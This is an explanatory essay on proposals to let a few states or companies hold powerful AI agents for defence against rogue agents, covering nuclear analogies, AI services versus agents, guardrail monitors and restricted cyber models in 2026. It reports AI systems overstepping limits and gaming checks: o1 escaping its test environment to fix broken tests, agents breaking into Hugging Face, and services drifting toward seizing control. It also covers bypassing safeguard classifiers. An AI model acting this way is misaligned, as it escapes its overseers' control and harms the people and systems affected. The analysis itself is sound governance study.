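# Two-tier regimes for AI agents: enforcers who hold what everyone else is denied

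## AI services, AI agents and regimes with two classes of member

A two-tier regime for AI agents is a set of rules that would let a few states, companies or agencies hold powerful autonomous AI systems and forbid them to everyone else. Most of the world would use only AI services, which carry out bounded tasks on request. The few would keep agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision, and would use them to defend everyone against rogue agents, meaning those that act outside the control of the people responsible for them or were built in breach of the ban. The usual model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and binds all its other members to forgo nuclear weapons, though the comparison fits less well than it first appears to.

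### One task done two ways

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. Suppose a programmer at a hospital submits two thousand lines of code from its surgery-scheduling program and asks whether an attacker could exploit them. The service returns three suspect passages with a proposed fix for each, then stops. The programmer may apply the fixes, ignore them or ask again, and nothing on the hospital's network changes until she acts.

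An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Suppose the same hospital gives a system a login, permission to scan every machine and change its settings, and a single standing instruction to keep intruders out. At three in the morning, the system detects an unfamiliar connection to the scheduling server. It searches the logs, traces the connection to a flaw in the code, writes a small attack program to confirm the flaw, patches the server, and cuts two other machines off the network in case the intruder has reached them. Nobody asked for these specific steps. If one of the two machines was running the monitors on a ward, the staff would find out only after it had been disconnected.

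*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) breaks this difference into four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people), goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale has six levels. The code checker would be near the bottom, at level 1, where a system does a single automated task and a person directly oversees the rest. The network guard would be close to level 4, where a system does everything by itself in certain circumstances and a person steps in otherwise. The gap in efficacy is even wider, since the checker affects the network only through the programmer and the guard affects it directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard level 5, full autonomy, as undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities limited and its alignment robust. That condition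 would be awkward to apply to a defensive agent, because its value lies in having large effects.

Scales have no natural place to draw a line, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that the law had no clear definition of agentic AI at the end of 2025. It adds that Singapore's governance framework for such systems acknowledges the lack of consensus and lists common features instead, chiefly "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps. Plenty of harmless software meets that description. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that arranges an overseas holiday by splitting the job into parts, making a plan and carrying it out. It takes many steps, but the goal is modest and the job ends. People worried about catastrophe do not want a treaty that bans such agents, so the drafters of a ban would have to specify how much autonomy to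 prohibit, and over what.

They would also have to deal with the fact that one model can serve in both roles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of the same underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, likewise attributes a system's autonomy to how people configure it, and its range of possible actions to its tools. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool that reaches it. The hospital could therefore do much of the work of turning its code checker into a network guard without altering the model, by adding a login, some tools and a short program that feeds each result back in as the next request. A ban on agents would have to cover permissions, tools and ways of running a model. The alternative is to withhold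 every model that someone could turn into a dangerous agent, which would also deny excluded parties many services.

### Comprehensive services, and the party who builds an agent anyway

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest statement of the idea that the world could rely mostly on AI services. Drexler called his model comprehensive AI services. In this model, AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate one after another. Developers thus acquire services that help create more services, until together they can perform any task people want done at a superhuman level. No single system has all the abilities or pursues goals across all of them. Drexler's standard example is a translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge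 of chemistry, history and human motives but would still only translate text. The model includes agents as "a class of service-providing products", which people may order for particular jobs but which the general progress of AI does not require.

Drexler uses "service" more broadly than the definition above. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he counted self-driving cars as both agents and services, because they plan and decide but only in pursuit of bounded tasks. He thought the world could do without the general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. His model lends some support to a ban on such agents, but very little to a ban on everything that plans. Not all his readers accepted that the general agent would lack buyers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary from 2019, objected that if services turn out less effective than such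 an agent, there will be pressure to build one.

Drexler himself thought it likely that people would build artificial general intelligence (in his usage, a single agent with general abilities) "unless actively prevented". He wrote that the services that design useful products could also design a dangerous agent, and he found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents.

Two-tier proposals are meant to solve the problem that one unrestrained party can endanger everyone, even if almost all the others hold back. Suppose that 200 parties are able to build a dangerous agent, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only five parties are able to build one, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a small club is attractive.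 The comparison assumes that the rules really do leave the other 195 unable to build, and that membership does not make the five more reckless. If the five race one another, each one's chance of building a dangerous agent could rise above 1 percent.

Even a 5 percent yearly chance that prevention fails leaves people wanting a defence. Drexler hoped that AI services would supply it. Those who doubt this ask for a defensive exception, a clause that lets some party keep or use the banned thing for protection. An exception that covers only some parties creates two tiers.

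### Holders and enforcers

In a two-tier regime, a holder is a party that the rules allow to have the restricted technology, and an excluded party is a state, company or person that the rules forbid to have it. An enforcer is a holder that is allowed the technology because it has a duty to defend others or to enforce the ban. Some holders, including the best known, are not enforcers.

In the treaty text published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states have the status because they already had the bomb when the drafters fixed the date. Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping other states acquire them. No article requires them to defend a member that has given up such weapons, or to act against a member that breaks its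 commitments.

The United Nations Charter does provide for enforcement. Its member states give the Security Council the main responsibility for keeping international peace and promise to carry out its decisions. The Council may order economic measures and, if those fall short, military action. It has five permanent members, named in Article 23, and ten elected ones. Any of the five can block a decision on substance, and their chiefs of staff form the committee that is to direct any forces under the Council's command. The duty to enforce is still looser than the word "enforcer" suggests, because it belongs to the Council as a whole, every UN member undertakes to contribute forces, and no provision compels a permanent member to vote for action. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement, but not when it is deciding on sanctions or force, so a permanent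 member can veto enforcement against itself.

The same five countries have special status under both the NPT and the UN Charter, which may be why people so readily think of the NPT as a system of guardians. A proposal for AI agents that borrows the NPT's division of states and adds a duty to protect combines the two treaties, and it needs separate arguments for the division and the duty. The five countries had the bomb first, which may explain why nobody took it from them but is no evidence that they would be good at defending others.

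### Permission to possess, to use and to develop further

"Allowed to have agents" can mean allowed to possess an agent, to use one, or to develop the technology further. In practice, possessing an agent means keeping a copy of its trained parameters and being able to run it. Using one means setting it tasks, and developing the technology means training a stronger successor. Possession tends to get the most attention with nuclear weapons, but the three permissions are separate there too. The NPT leaves the five nuclear-weapon states in possession of their weapons but contains no licence to use them. Its only provision on improving the weapons is a general undertaking to negotiate disarmament and an end to the arms race. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* bears only on further development, so a state could comply with it and keep every warhead it owns. Its preamble presents an end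 to all nuclear explosions as a way of "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons".

AI customers routinely use models that they do not possess. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after their release to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government later let Mythos 5 return for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". A developer can withdraw a model in this way only while its customers have no copies, so nobody could have recalled an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

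So an AI regime has options that a nuclear one lacks. A single body might possess a defensive agent that many parties use under supervision, or an enforcer might be allowed to run its existing agent but forbidden to train a better one. The second option matters for racing, because an enforcer with the right to develop further could keep extending its lead. But possession, use and development are hard to keep separate. Whoever has a copy of an agent can usually run and retrain it, and a party with free use of a capable agent can use it for AI research, which is itself a form of development.

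### What a two-tier regime is not

A licence open to anyone who qualifies is one of four other arrangements that leave some people with a technology and others without it. People who fail a driving test can practise and take it again, whereas no new state can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to have exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Much depends on whether outsiders can learn the criteria and meet them, and a licence whose terms applicants cannot discover works much like a closed class. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports confusion over a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models.

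An export control restricts supply but does not forbid the would-be buyer to make the item at home. The NPT has such a rule in Article III, which lets members supply nuclear material and specialized equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under inspection. But Article II divides the membership in two, because in it the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to manufacture or acquire the weapons at all. The June directive against foreign users was closer to an export control, since it did not prohibit anyone abroad from training a comparable model.

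In a commercial monopoly, no rule excludes anyone. Rivals lack the money, chips or know-how, or the owner prefers not to sell. Anthropic, for example, initially chose the handful of partners that were offered its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing. By July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies got access. If so, the government was beginning to restrict access that the company had controlled, though there was still no ban on building such models.

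Finally, an equal ban, such as the test-ban treaty, sets the same terms for every party, including the most powerful. The same terms can still affect parties differently, because a state that has already tested many designs gives up less by stopping than one that has tested none.

| Arrangement | What outsiders lack | What the privileged may do | Duty to protect others | Way in for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
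| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Possess them; no licence to use; a duty to negotiate disarmament but no fixed limit on development | None | None; the cut-off date has passed |
| UN Security Council | A permanent seat and a veto | Authorize or block force; the privilege is authority, not a weapon | Yes, through the Council | Amendment of the Charter |
| Police firearms, where civilians may not carry guns | Guns | Carry and use them within rules on force; makers develop them | Yes | Joining the police |
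| Restricted AI models, mid-2026 | The newest models | Selected customers use them; developers possess and improve them | No general duty; many users defend their own systems | Selection by the developer or the government |

Only the police clearly combine a restricted weapon with a duty to protect the people who lack it. They answer to courts and governments that can disarm them, whereas the great powers answer to no comparable authority.

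Whether AI needs a two-tier regime depends first on whether defence against rogue agents requires other agents, or whether AI services under human control would be enough. If agents are required, the next questions are whether the NPT's bargain could work for software and whether excluded states would accept it. It is also unclear whether confining agents to a few holders would slow the race to build stronger ones or concentrate it among those holders, and whether the United States and China could run such a system together. An enforcer's own agents or leaders could become the threat, which raises the questions of who could inspect the enforcers and who has the right to appoint them. A ban on agents for everyone or a single international holder would avoid some of these difficulties, but the drawbacks of these alternatives have to be compared with those of two tiers.

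## Does defending against rogue agents require agents?

People who want a few parties to keep powerful agents usually argue from necessity. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rogue agents will appear, whatever the rules forbid.
2. Only a defender with comparable capability can stop them.
3. That capability must take the form of agents, because services wait for people to act.
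4. Agents of that kind are too dangerous for everyone to have.
5. Therefore a few parties must hold such agents and defend everyone else with them.

The conclusion goes further than the premises support. If true, the premises would show that somebody must be able to deploy a powerful agent when a rogue one appears, but not that several rival states should have this ability or that the agent should keep running between emergencies. The argument can also use "agent" in different senses. One coding assistant in the hands of criminals is enough to show that rogue agents appear, but the claim that only an equally powerful agent can stop them is plausible mainly for a superintelligent system running uncontrolled on thousands of machines.

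### How capable a defender has to be

Rogue agents will very likely appear. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose AI systems that do not act, but they expect that hostile people may turn such systems into dangerous agents. A user could do this by querying the system in a loop and having other software carry out its answers, much as the hospital could turn its code checker into a network guard. They think regulations and treaties can reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

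A milder case has already occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, and that the agent had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts and warned the targets. Its investigators used its Claude model to sift the records, but nobody sent a second agent to fight the first. Closing the accounts worked only because the hackers had no copy of the model.

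Drexler thinks a prepared world could defend itself even against a much stronger attacker. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a "superpower". An agent has a superpower in an area such as hacking or strategy only if its ability there substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at a time, and none has it if others can do similar things. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards. An agent that could have overrun the world of 2019 might fail against security systems that are equally advanced and have far more computers, sensors and equipment.

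This supports the premise about comparable capability, at least for civilization as a whole, but it leaves open what the defending systems would be doing. Some defences don't depend on outsmarting the attacker. Drexler mentions operating systems that engineers can mathematically prove secure. Most software has no such proof, however, and its defenders have to close every route because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender's AI service finds 95 of them. An attacker with the same service will mostly find the same 95, which the defender has already fixed, but an attacker with a better service could find some of the other five. So the defender needs comparable skill at finding flaws and needs to use it first, but neither requires a system that acts on its own.

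### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler expects defenders to have a head start because of the order in which technologies arrive. The AI services that would make a superintelligent agent possible could also provide strategic advice and security, and they will exist, or readily could, before anyone builds the agent. Earlier writers worried about scenarios in which people face such an agent without comparable capabilities of their own.

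Preparation would begin with design contests in which red-team AI systems devise attacks and blue-team systems devise ways to block them. The simulated physics could favour the attackers while the defenders received much larger resources, so that a winning defence had an ample margin of safety. The defenders would deploy the resulting defences before they were needed. They would also keep physical capabilities under continuous surveillance, to establish an upper bound on what any untrusted party could do, and use physical measures to forestall threats. Crude security might require harsh restrictions on everyone's resources, but Drexler hopes that better design would allow milder ones.

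Drexler calls these security services "impartial" and assumes that preparation goes "unopposed". He sets aside how people's interests and perceptions would affect the plan, and does not settle who would run the services or under what law. These are large omissions, because he also describes the security dilemma, in which one state's nominally defensive weapons threaten its neighbours and drive an arms race. A government asked to admit a rival's sensors to its data centres might well oppose the preparation. Elsewhere in his report, Drexler allows that fast progress with proprietary tools could open a wide gap between the leading developer and the rest. The leader might then be the only party able to provide the services, and would be a holder whether or not anyone had chosen it.

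The word "services" is also hard to apply to the security systems Drexler proposes. He would give them large advantages in gathering intelligence, planning tactics and deploying equipment, and would have them prevent threats as well as respond to them. A system that did all this with little human direction would be an agent in the ordinary sense. Drexler argues that defence can do without agents that pursue open-ended goals, which is a narrower claim than that it can do without agents altogether, and easier to support.

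### Fast tactics and slow strategy

The most obvious reason to let software act alone is that it reacts faster than people. Drexler accepts this reason for tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile, where a side that refused to automate might lose. He rejects it for strategy. American planners, for example, have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming response at short notice. People can deliberate over a plan in advance and have machines carry out the urgent parts. Drexler adds that better judgement in AI systems doesn't force anyone to hand over the choice either, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan those options and choose by instinct.

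The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that such arrangements last. "Tool AI" is an older name for a system that informs people and leaves the acting to them. Part of Gwern's case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, human oversight takes half of a trading program's time, so faster software can at most double its speed. In security, if isolating an infected machine takes ten minutes and nine of those are spent waiting for an analyst, removing the analyst would save nine minutes, compared with one minute from perfecting the software.

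Gwern also describes what happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the program and won games by choosing well among its suggestions. By about 2007, the human players' choices were increasingly losing games, sometimes through a slip of the mouse. This is a problem for Drexler's idea of a leader who chooses from a menu. But people were still useful for preparing openings before the game, which is close to the role Drexler gives strategists. Chess also has an agreed goal, whereas in a war or a large cyberattack people disagree about what to protect and what to give up to protect it, so there may be no correct move for the machine to find.

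The line between tactics and strategy is least helpful when a decision is urgent and high-stakes, as when a defender has thirty seconds to decide whether to cut a country's power grid off from the internet. Drexler says that human-approved strategies could allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". If those strategies are loose enough, though, the software will still be making strategic choices. Fast systems can also make mistakes quickly. In July 2024, with no attacker or AI agent involved, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which has deep access to the computers it protects, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

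### Whether agents are also better thinkers

Gwern's second argument does not depend on speed. A system that can act chooses which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next, so it often learns more efficiently. A clinical trial that can stop early or change direction has the same advantage over one with a fixed design. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can become a tool by only communicating, so with enough data to learn when action helps, it should always do at least as well as a tool and sometimes better.

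This argument is weak support for a defensive exception because many of Gwern's "actions" take place inside the computation, such as focusing on the relevant parts of an input, selecting training examples and adjusting the learning rate. A code checker can benefit from all of these and still only return a list of suspect passages. A ban on agents, by contrast, would restrict the freedom to change things in the world. That freedom may help a defender, for instance to test a suspected flaw on a live server, but the defender can often test a copy instead. The proof also compares the best agent with the best tool, whereas a defender only needs something good enough. It matters most in competition, where an attacker may keep improving beyond that point.

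Richard Ngo raises a more serious objection to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks do not divide neatly. Defending a country's networks would require separate services to search logs, find flaws, judge an intruder's purpose and decide which systems to sacrifice, as well as an overseer to coordinate them. The overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it would closely resemble the agent the services were meant to replace.

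Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer, too, into bounded services. Their disagreement is then about how much this would reduce performance, and neither of them had measurements. Ngo also expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, and he doubts that global coordination will prevent people from building them. He still thinks that a superintelligent system made up of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If he is right about both performance and safety, the defender has to choose between the stronger system and the safer one.

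Services may also drift towards agency. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes a tool asked to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to set it to work as an agent. A service asked how to protect a power grid might likewise recommend being put in charge of the grid. Its owners could refuse, but refusing would be harder during an attack. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether engineers want it or not. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. On this view, a world that permits only services would still have to test whether they had become agents.

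### A guardrail that does not act

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out this drift by design. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would average over those theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data, and return a probability for any proposed answer. The system would keep no memory of earlier questions.

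As a guardrail, the system would check each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. It would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They acknowledge that the inference methods they rely on have so far worked only on small, specialized problems, and that more research is needed to show whether a guardrail could contain a general agent that hides its goals.

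The main limitation of a guardrail for defence is that it restrains only an agent whose operator has installed it. Someone who builds an agent in breach of a ban will not submit its plans to a guardrail. Scientist AI could make an enforcer's agents safer and help people analyse an attack or design a vaccine, but it could not by itself disconnect an intruder.

A fixed threshold also works poorly in emergencies. Suppose that cutting off a hospital server has a 5 percent chance of injuring a patient, while leaving an intruder on it has a 20 percent chance. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm would keep the server connected, the more dangerous option, because it assesses only the proposed action. A guardrail designed for defense would have to compare the risks of acting and waiting. That is possible in principle, but someone would first have to decide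 whose injuries count and how much.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that non-agentic AI would be enough. Near the end of their paper, they write that a safe, agentic superintelligence "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system". They do not know whether anyone can build one safely, and propose using Scientist AI to help find out. Their statement lends the necessity argument some support because it comes from critics of agents, but it does not justify deploying such an agent before researchers have answered the safety question.

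### How much autonomy cyber defence has used

Working computer security systems offer better evidence than a general comparison of tools and agents, as long as we consider what each system was free to do. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that searched open-source programs for planted flaws and wrote patches, with no human help once the round had begun. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems were highly autonomous, but within narrow limits. The organizers had fixed the programs, the budget and the deadline, and a patch changed nothing on anyone's network until a person installed it.

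Google DeepMind's CodeMender also works in many steps, tracing the cause of a flaw and testing its own repairs. The company reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed twelve flaws. The company AISLE said that its AI system had found all twelve, and that the maintainers had accepted the system's proposed patches for five of them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies the same kind of work to its partners' software.

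Some commercial products act without waiting for human approval. Microsoft's Defender can disable a compromised account or isolate a device during an attack. It can take only a few kinds of action, though, and security staff can undo them. It is a working example of Drexler's automated tactics, and it needs nothing close to general intelligence.

These cases are evidence that capable defence need not be strongly agentic. They also count somewhat against the claim that letting everyone have capable defensive systems is too dangerous, because the finalists in DARPA's contest released their systems as open-source software. A program that finds flaws can also help an attacker, but the organizers judged that defenders would gain more. It is uncertain whether that remains true for much stronger systems. The cases also don't cover the situation that proponents of an exception fear most, in which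 a capable agent has already spread through many networks and changes its methods faster than people can review a response. Success at repairing software before an attack is only weak evidence of success at expelling such an agent.

### The smallpox virus in two laboratories

Smallpox is a hard case for the view that defence never justifies keeping the dangerous thing. In 1978, smallpox virus from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer and the last person known to have died of the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up until only two held declared stocks, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The WHO's advisers then recommended that these two destroy theirs by the end of 1993.

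The date passed, as did later ones in 1995, 1999 and 2002. Governments and scientists who wanted to keep the virus argued that someone might hold an undeclared stock, and that research on defences required live samples. In 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine examined the second claim purpose by purpose. It found that the most compelling reason to keep the virus long term was to develop antiviral drugs. Sequencing the genomes of more samples might justify delaying the virus's destruction, but not keeping it indefinitely. Some new types of vaccine would require live smallpox virus, but the existing vaccine, which had eradicated the disease, did not, because it consists of a related virus called vaccinia.

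Later reviews for the WHO covered similar questions, and antiviral drugs remained the most persistent reason for keeping the virus. But even drug development needed the virus less than it seemed to. The United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in 2018. Researchers had tested it in monkeys infected with the smallpox virus, but the main evidence for approval came from monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses.

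The two laboratories still kept their stocks. An exception that starts as a research programme acquires staff, budgets and new questions, and rivalry gives each holder a reason not to give up its samples first. The fear of hidden stocks was also reasonable. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

The laboratories study smallpox in containment, whereas an enforcer would send its agents out to act. Smallpox is therefore a precedent for letting a few people study a contained rogue agent, but a much weaker one for letting them operate agents across the world's networks. The committee's method still carries over well to AI. One can ask what would be lost in each defensive task without agents, rather than whether defence as a whole needs them.

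| Defensive task | What the task seems to need | A lesser permission that might do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws in software | Many steps of analysis and testing, on a copy of the program | A service or short-lived agent; people install the repairs |
| Attack-and-defence design contests | Capable attackers that adapt to the defence | Agents confined to a simulation, deleted afterwards |
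| Studying how rogue agents behave | Possibly a contained specimen | Weaker models that show the same behaviour |
| Isolating infected machines in seconds | Action without prior approval | A short list of reversible steps, on named machines |
| Stopping an agent that spreads across many networks | Fast action in unfamiliar systems, perhaps with general planning | Shutting down the computers it runs on, if people can find them in time |

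### No agents, bounded agents or standing agents

A ban on all agents would be the easiest rule to state, and it would still allow advice, flaw-finding on request and a Scientist AI that answers questions. It would weaken defense most in tasks that must be done within seconds. Defenders could partly make up for this by building networks that need less intervention, with fewer connections, more provably secure software and manual controls that still work when everything else is down. But a strict ban would cover even the harmless programs that isolate a laptop at night, and governments seem unlikely to agree to that.

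Agents bounded in task and time would be enough for most of the entries in the table. Such an agent might be allowed to repair one program until midnight, or to isolate any of forty listed machines for up to an hour, but not to copy itself or extend its own mandate. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow agents may be safe enough to operate if their abilities and permitted actions are limited, but warn that several might collude. Ngo's overseer is also a problem here, because a hundred bounded agents under a coordinator that never switches off may amount to one general agent. The bounds would therefore have to apply to the coordinator too. Bounded agents also probably don't require a two-tier regime. If an agent can only patch a hospital's software, there is little reason to let five governments use it but not hospitals.

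That leaves standing general agents, which run continuously, plan across domains and choose their own means. The necessity argument can justify a permanent class of holders only if defense requires these agents, and the only task in the table that might require them is stopping a rogue agent that has already spread. Even then, they would be needed only if the rogue agent had enough computing power to be dangerous, people had failed to find or shut down the machines it uses, and no collection of bounded agents could contain it. Nobody can rule out that combination, and it becomes more likely with time if Ngo is right that unified agents will overtake services.

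A defender who takes the possibility seriously might want a general agent in reserve and, to be safe, would have to build and test it before an emergency. Permission to keep the agent switched off, with several keyholders needed to start it, is much narrower than permission to run it. Judging by the smallpox stocks, even that narrower permission would be hard to revoke.

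## Agents that developers and governments now reserve for selected users

No government has adopted a two-tier regime for AI agents, but since April 2026 American developers have restricted their strongest hacking systems to customers they select, and the US government has begun to take part in the selection. Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole, and it is only partial, because it limits who may use certain models but does not forbid anyone from building equally capable ones. It still gives some evidence about whether a small group with exclusive agents can defend everyone else, and about how long the exclusivity lasts.

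### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it is a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity comes from a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. A developer that trains a better programming agent may therefore also get a better hacking agent, even without intending to. AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* reports that the model can find and exploit flaws on its own and that it solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a specially prepared system.

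Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners access the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, so they do not have a copy of it. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

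The company said it restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. It expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, quoted this explanation on the day of the announcement. This reasoning supports giving the partners access first, but it doesn't imply that others should never get it.

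On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the newcomers are based in more than 15 countries and work in fields such as power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Excluded parties have some reason to accept this criterion, since a repair to widely used software also protects users who had no access to Mythos. But the criterion favours large suppliers over a small hospital that wants to check its own scheduling program.

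Even then, Anthropic was not entirely free to choose. According to AI Law Wiki, which cites reports by Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*, the Trump administration told the company on 30 April that it opposed giving access to about 70 more organizations. The larger expansion in June followed several weeks of discussions that included the government.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

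A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic changed the form of the restriction by releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests as well, because a wide margin makes it harder for a cleverly worded request to reach the dangerous functions.

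The company has kept this division in later versions, and in the autumn it offered Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The scores suggest that the public has nearly the same system for most work. In cybersecurity and some biology, however, an ordinary user may get no help at all.

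In a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent, and its Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent with safeguards off. Someone who found a general way around Opus 5.5's safeguards would have a system slightly better at this task than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had recently reserved for vetted organizations. Anthropic took these measurements itself, and a single benchmark can't establish how useful either model would be in a real attack.

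Security teams outside the selected group can also apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a similar one. This makes access more like a licence than membership of a closed group, although Anthropic both writes the criteria and judges the applications.

OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. In September it classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. It said it would limit the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, while the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards for some users through Daybreak. *Business Today* reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted initial access.

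### Use inside the laboratories

A developer's staff have the most privileged access. They can use a model before any customer, often without the safeguards that customers face, and the developer may keep a model in-house for as long as it likes. Some internal use is unavoidable because testing a model requires running it. But a company can also use an unreleased agent to work on its software or its next model. The company is then a holder in every sense, since it possesses the agent, uses it and develops it further.

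Restrictions on customers don't limit how developers use agents internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that many earlier governance proposals overlooked internal use. The issue attracted more attention after OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into the company Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators into its laboratories, and that one of them will have access to some unreleased models.

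### An executive order, then a directive

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduces the category "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

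The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Under the order, then, the government gets access before the trusted partners, and at least some small defenders are meant to get access too.

The government wants to use the most advanced models as well as review them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs the security agencies to make these models broadly available to their own staff. The Service also points out weaknesses in the voluntary review. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that collect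 sensitive details about many models could also attract attackers.

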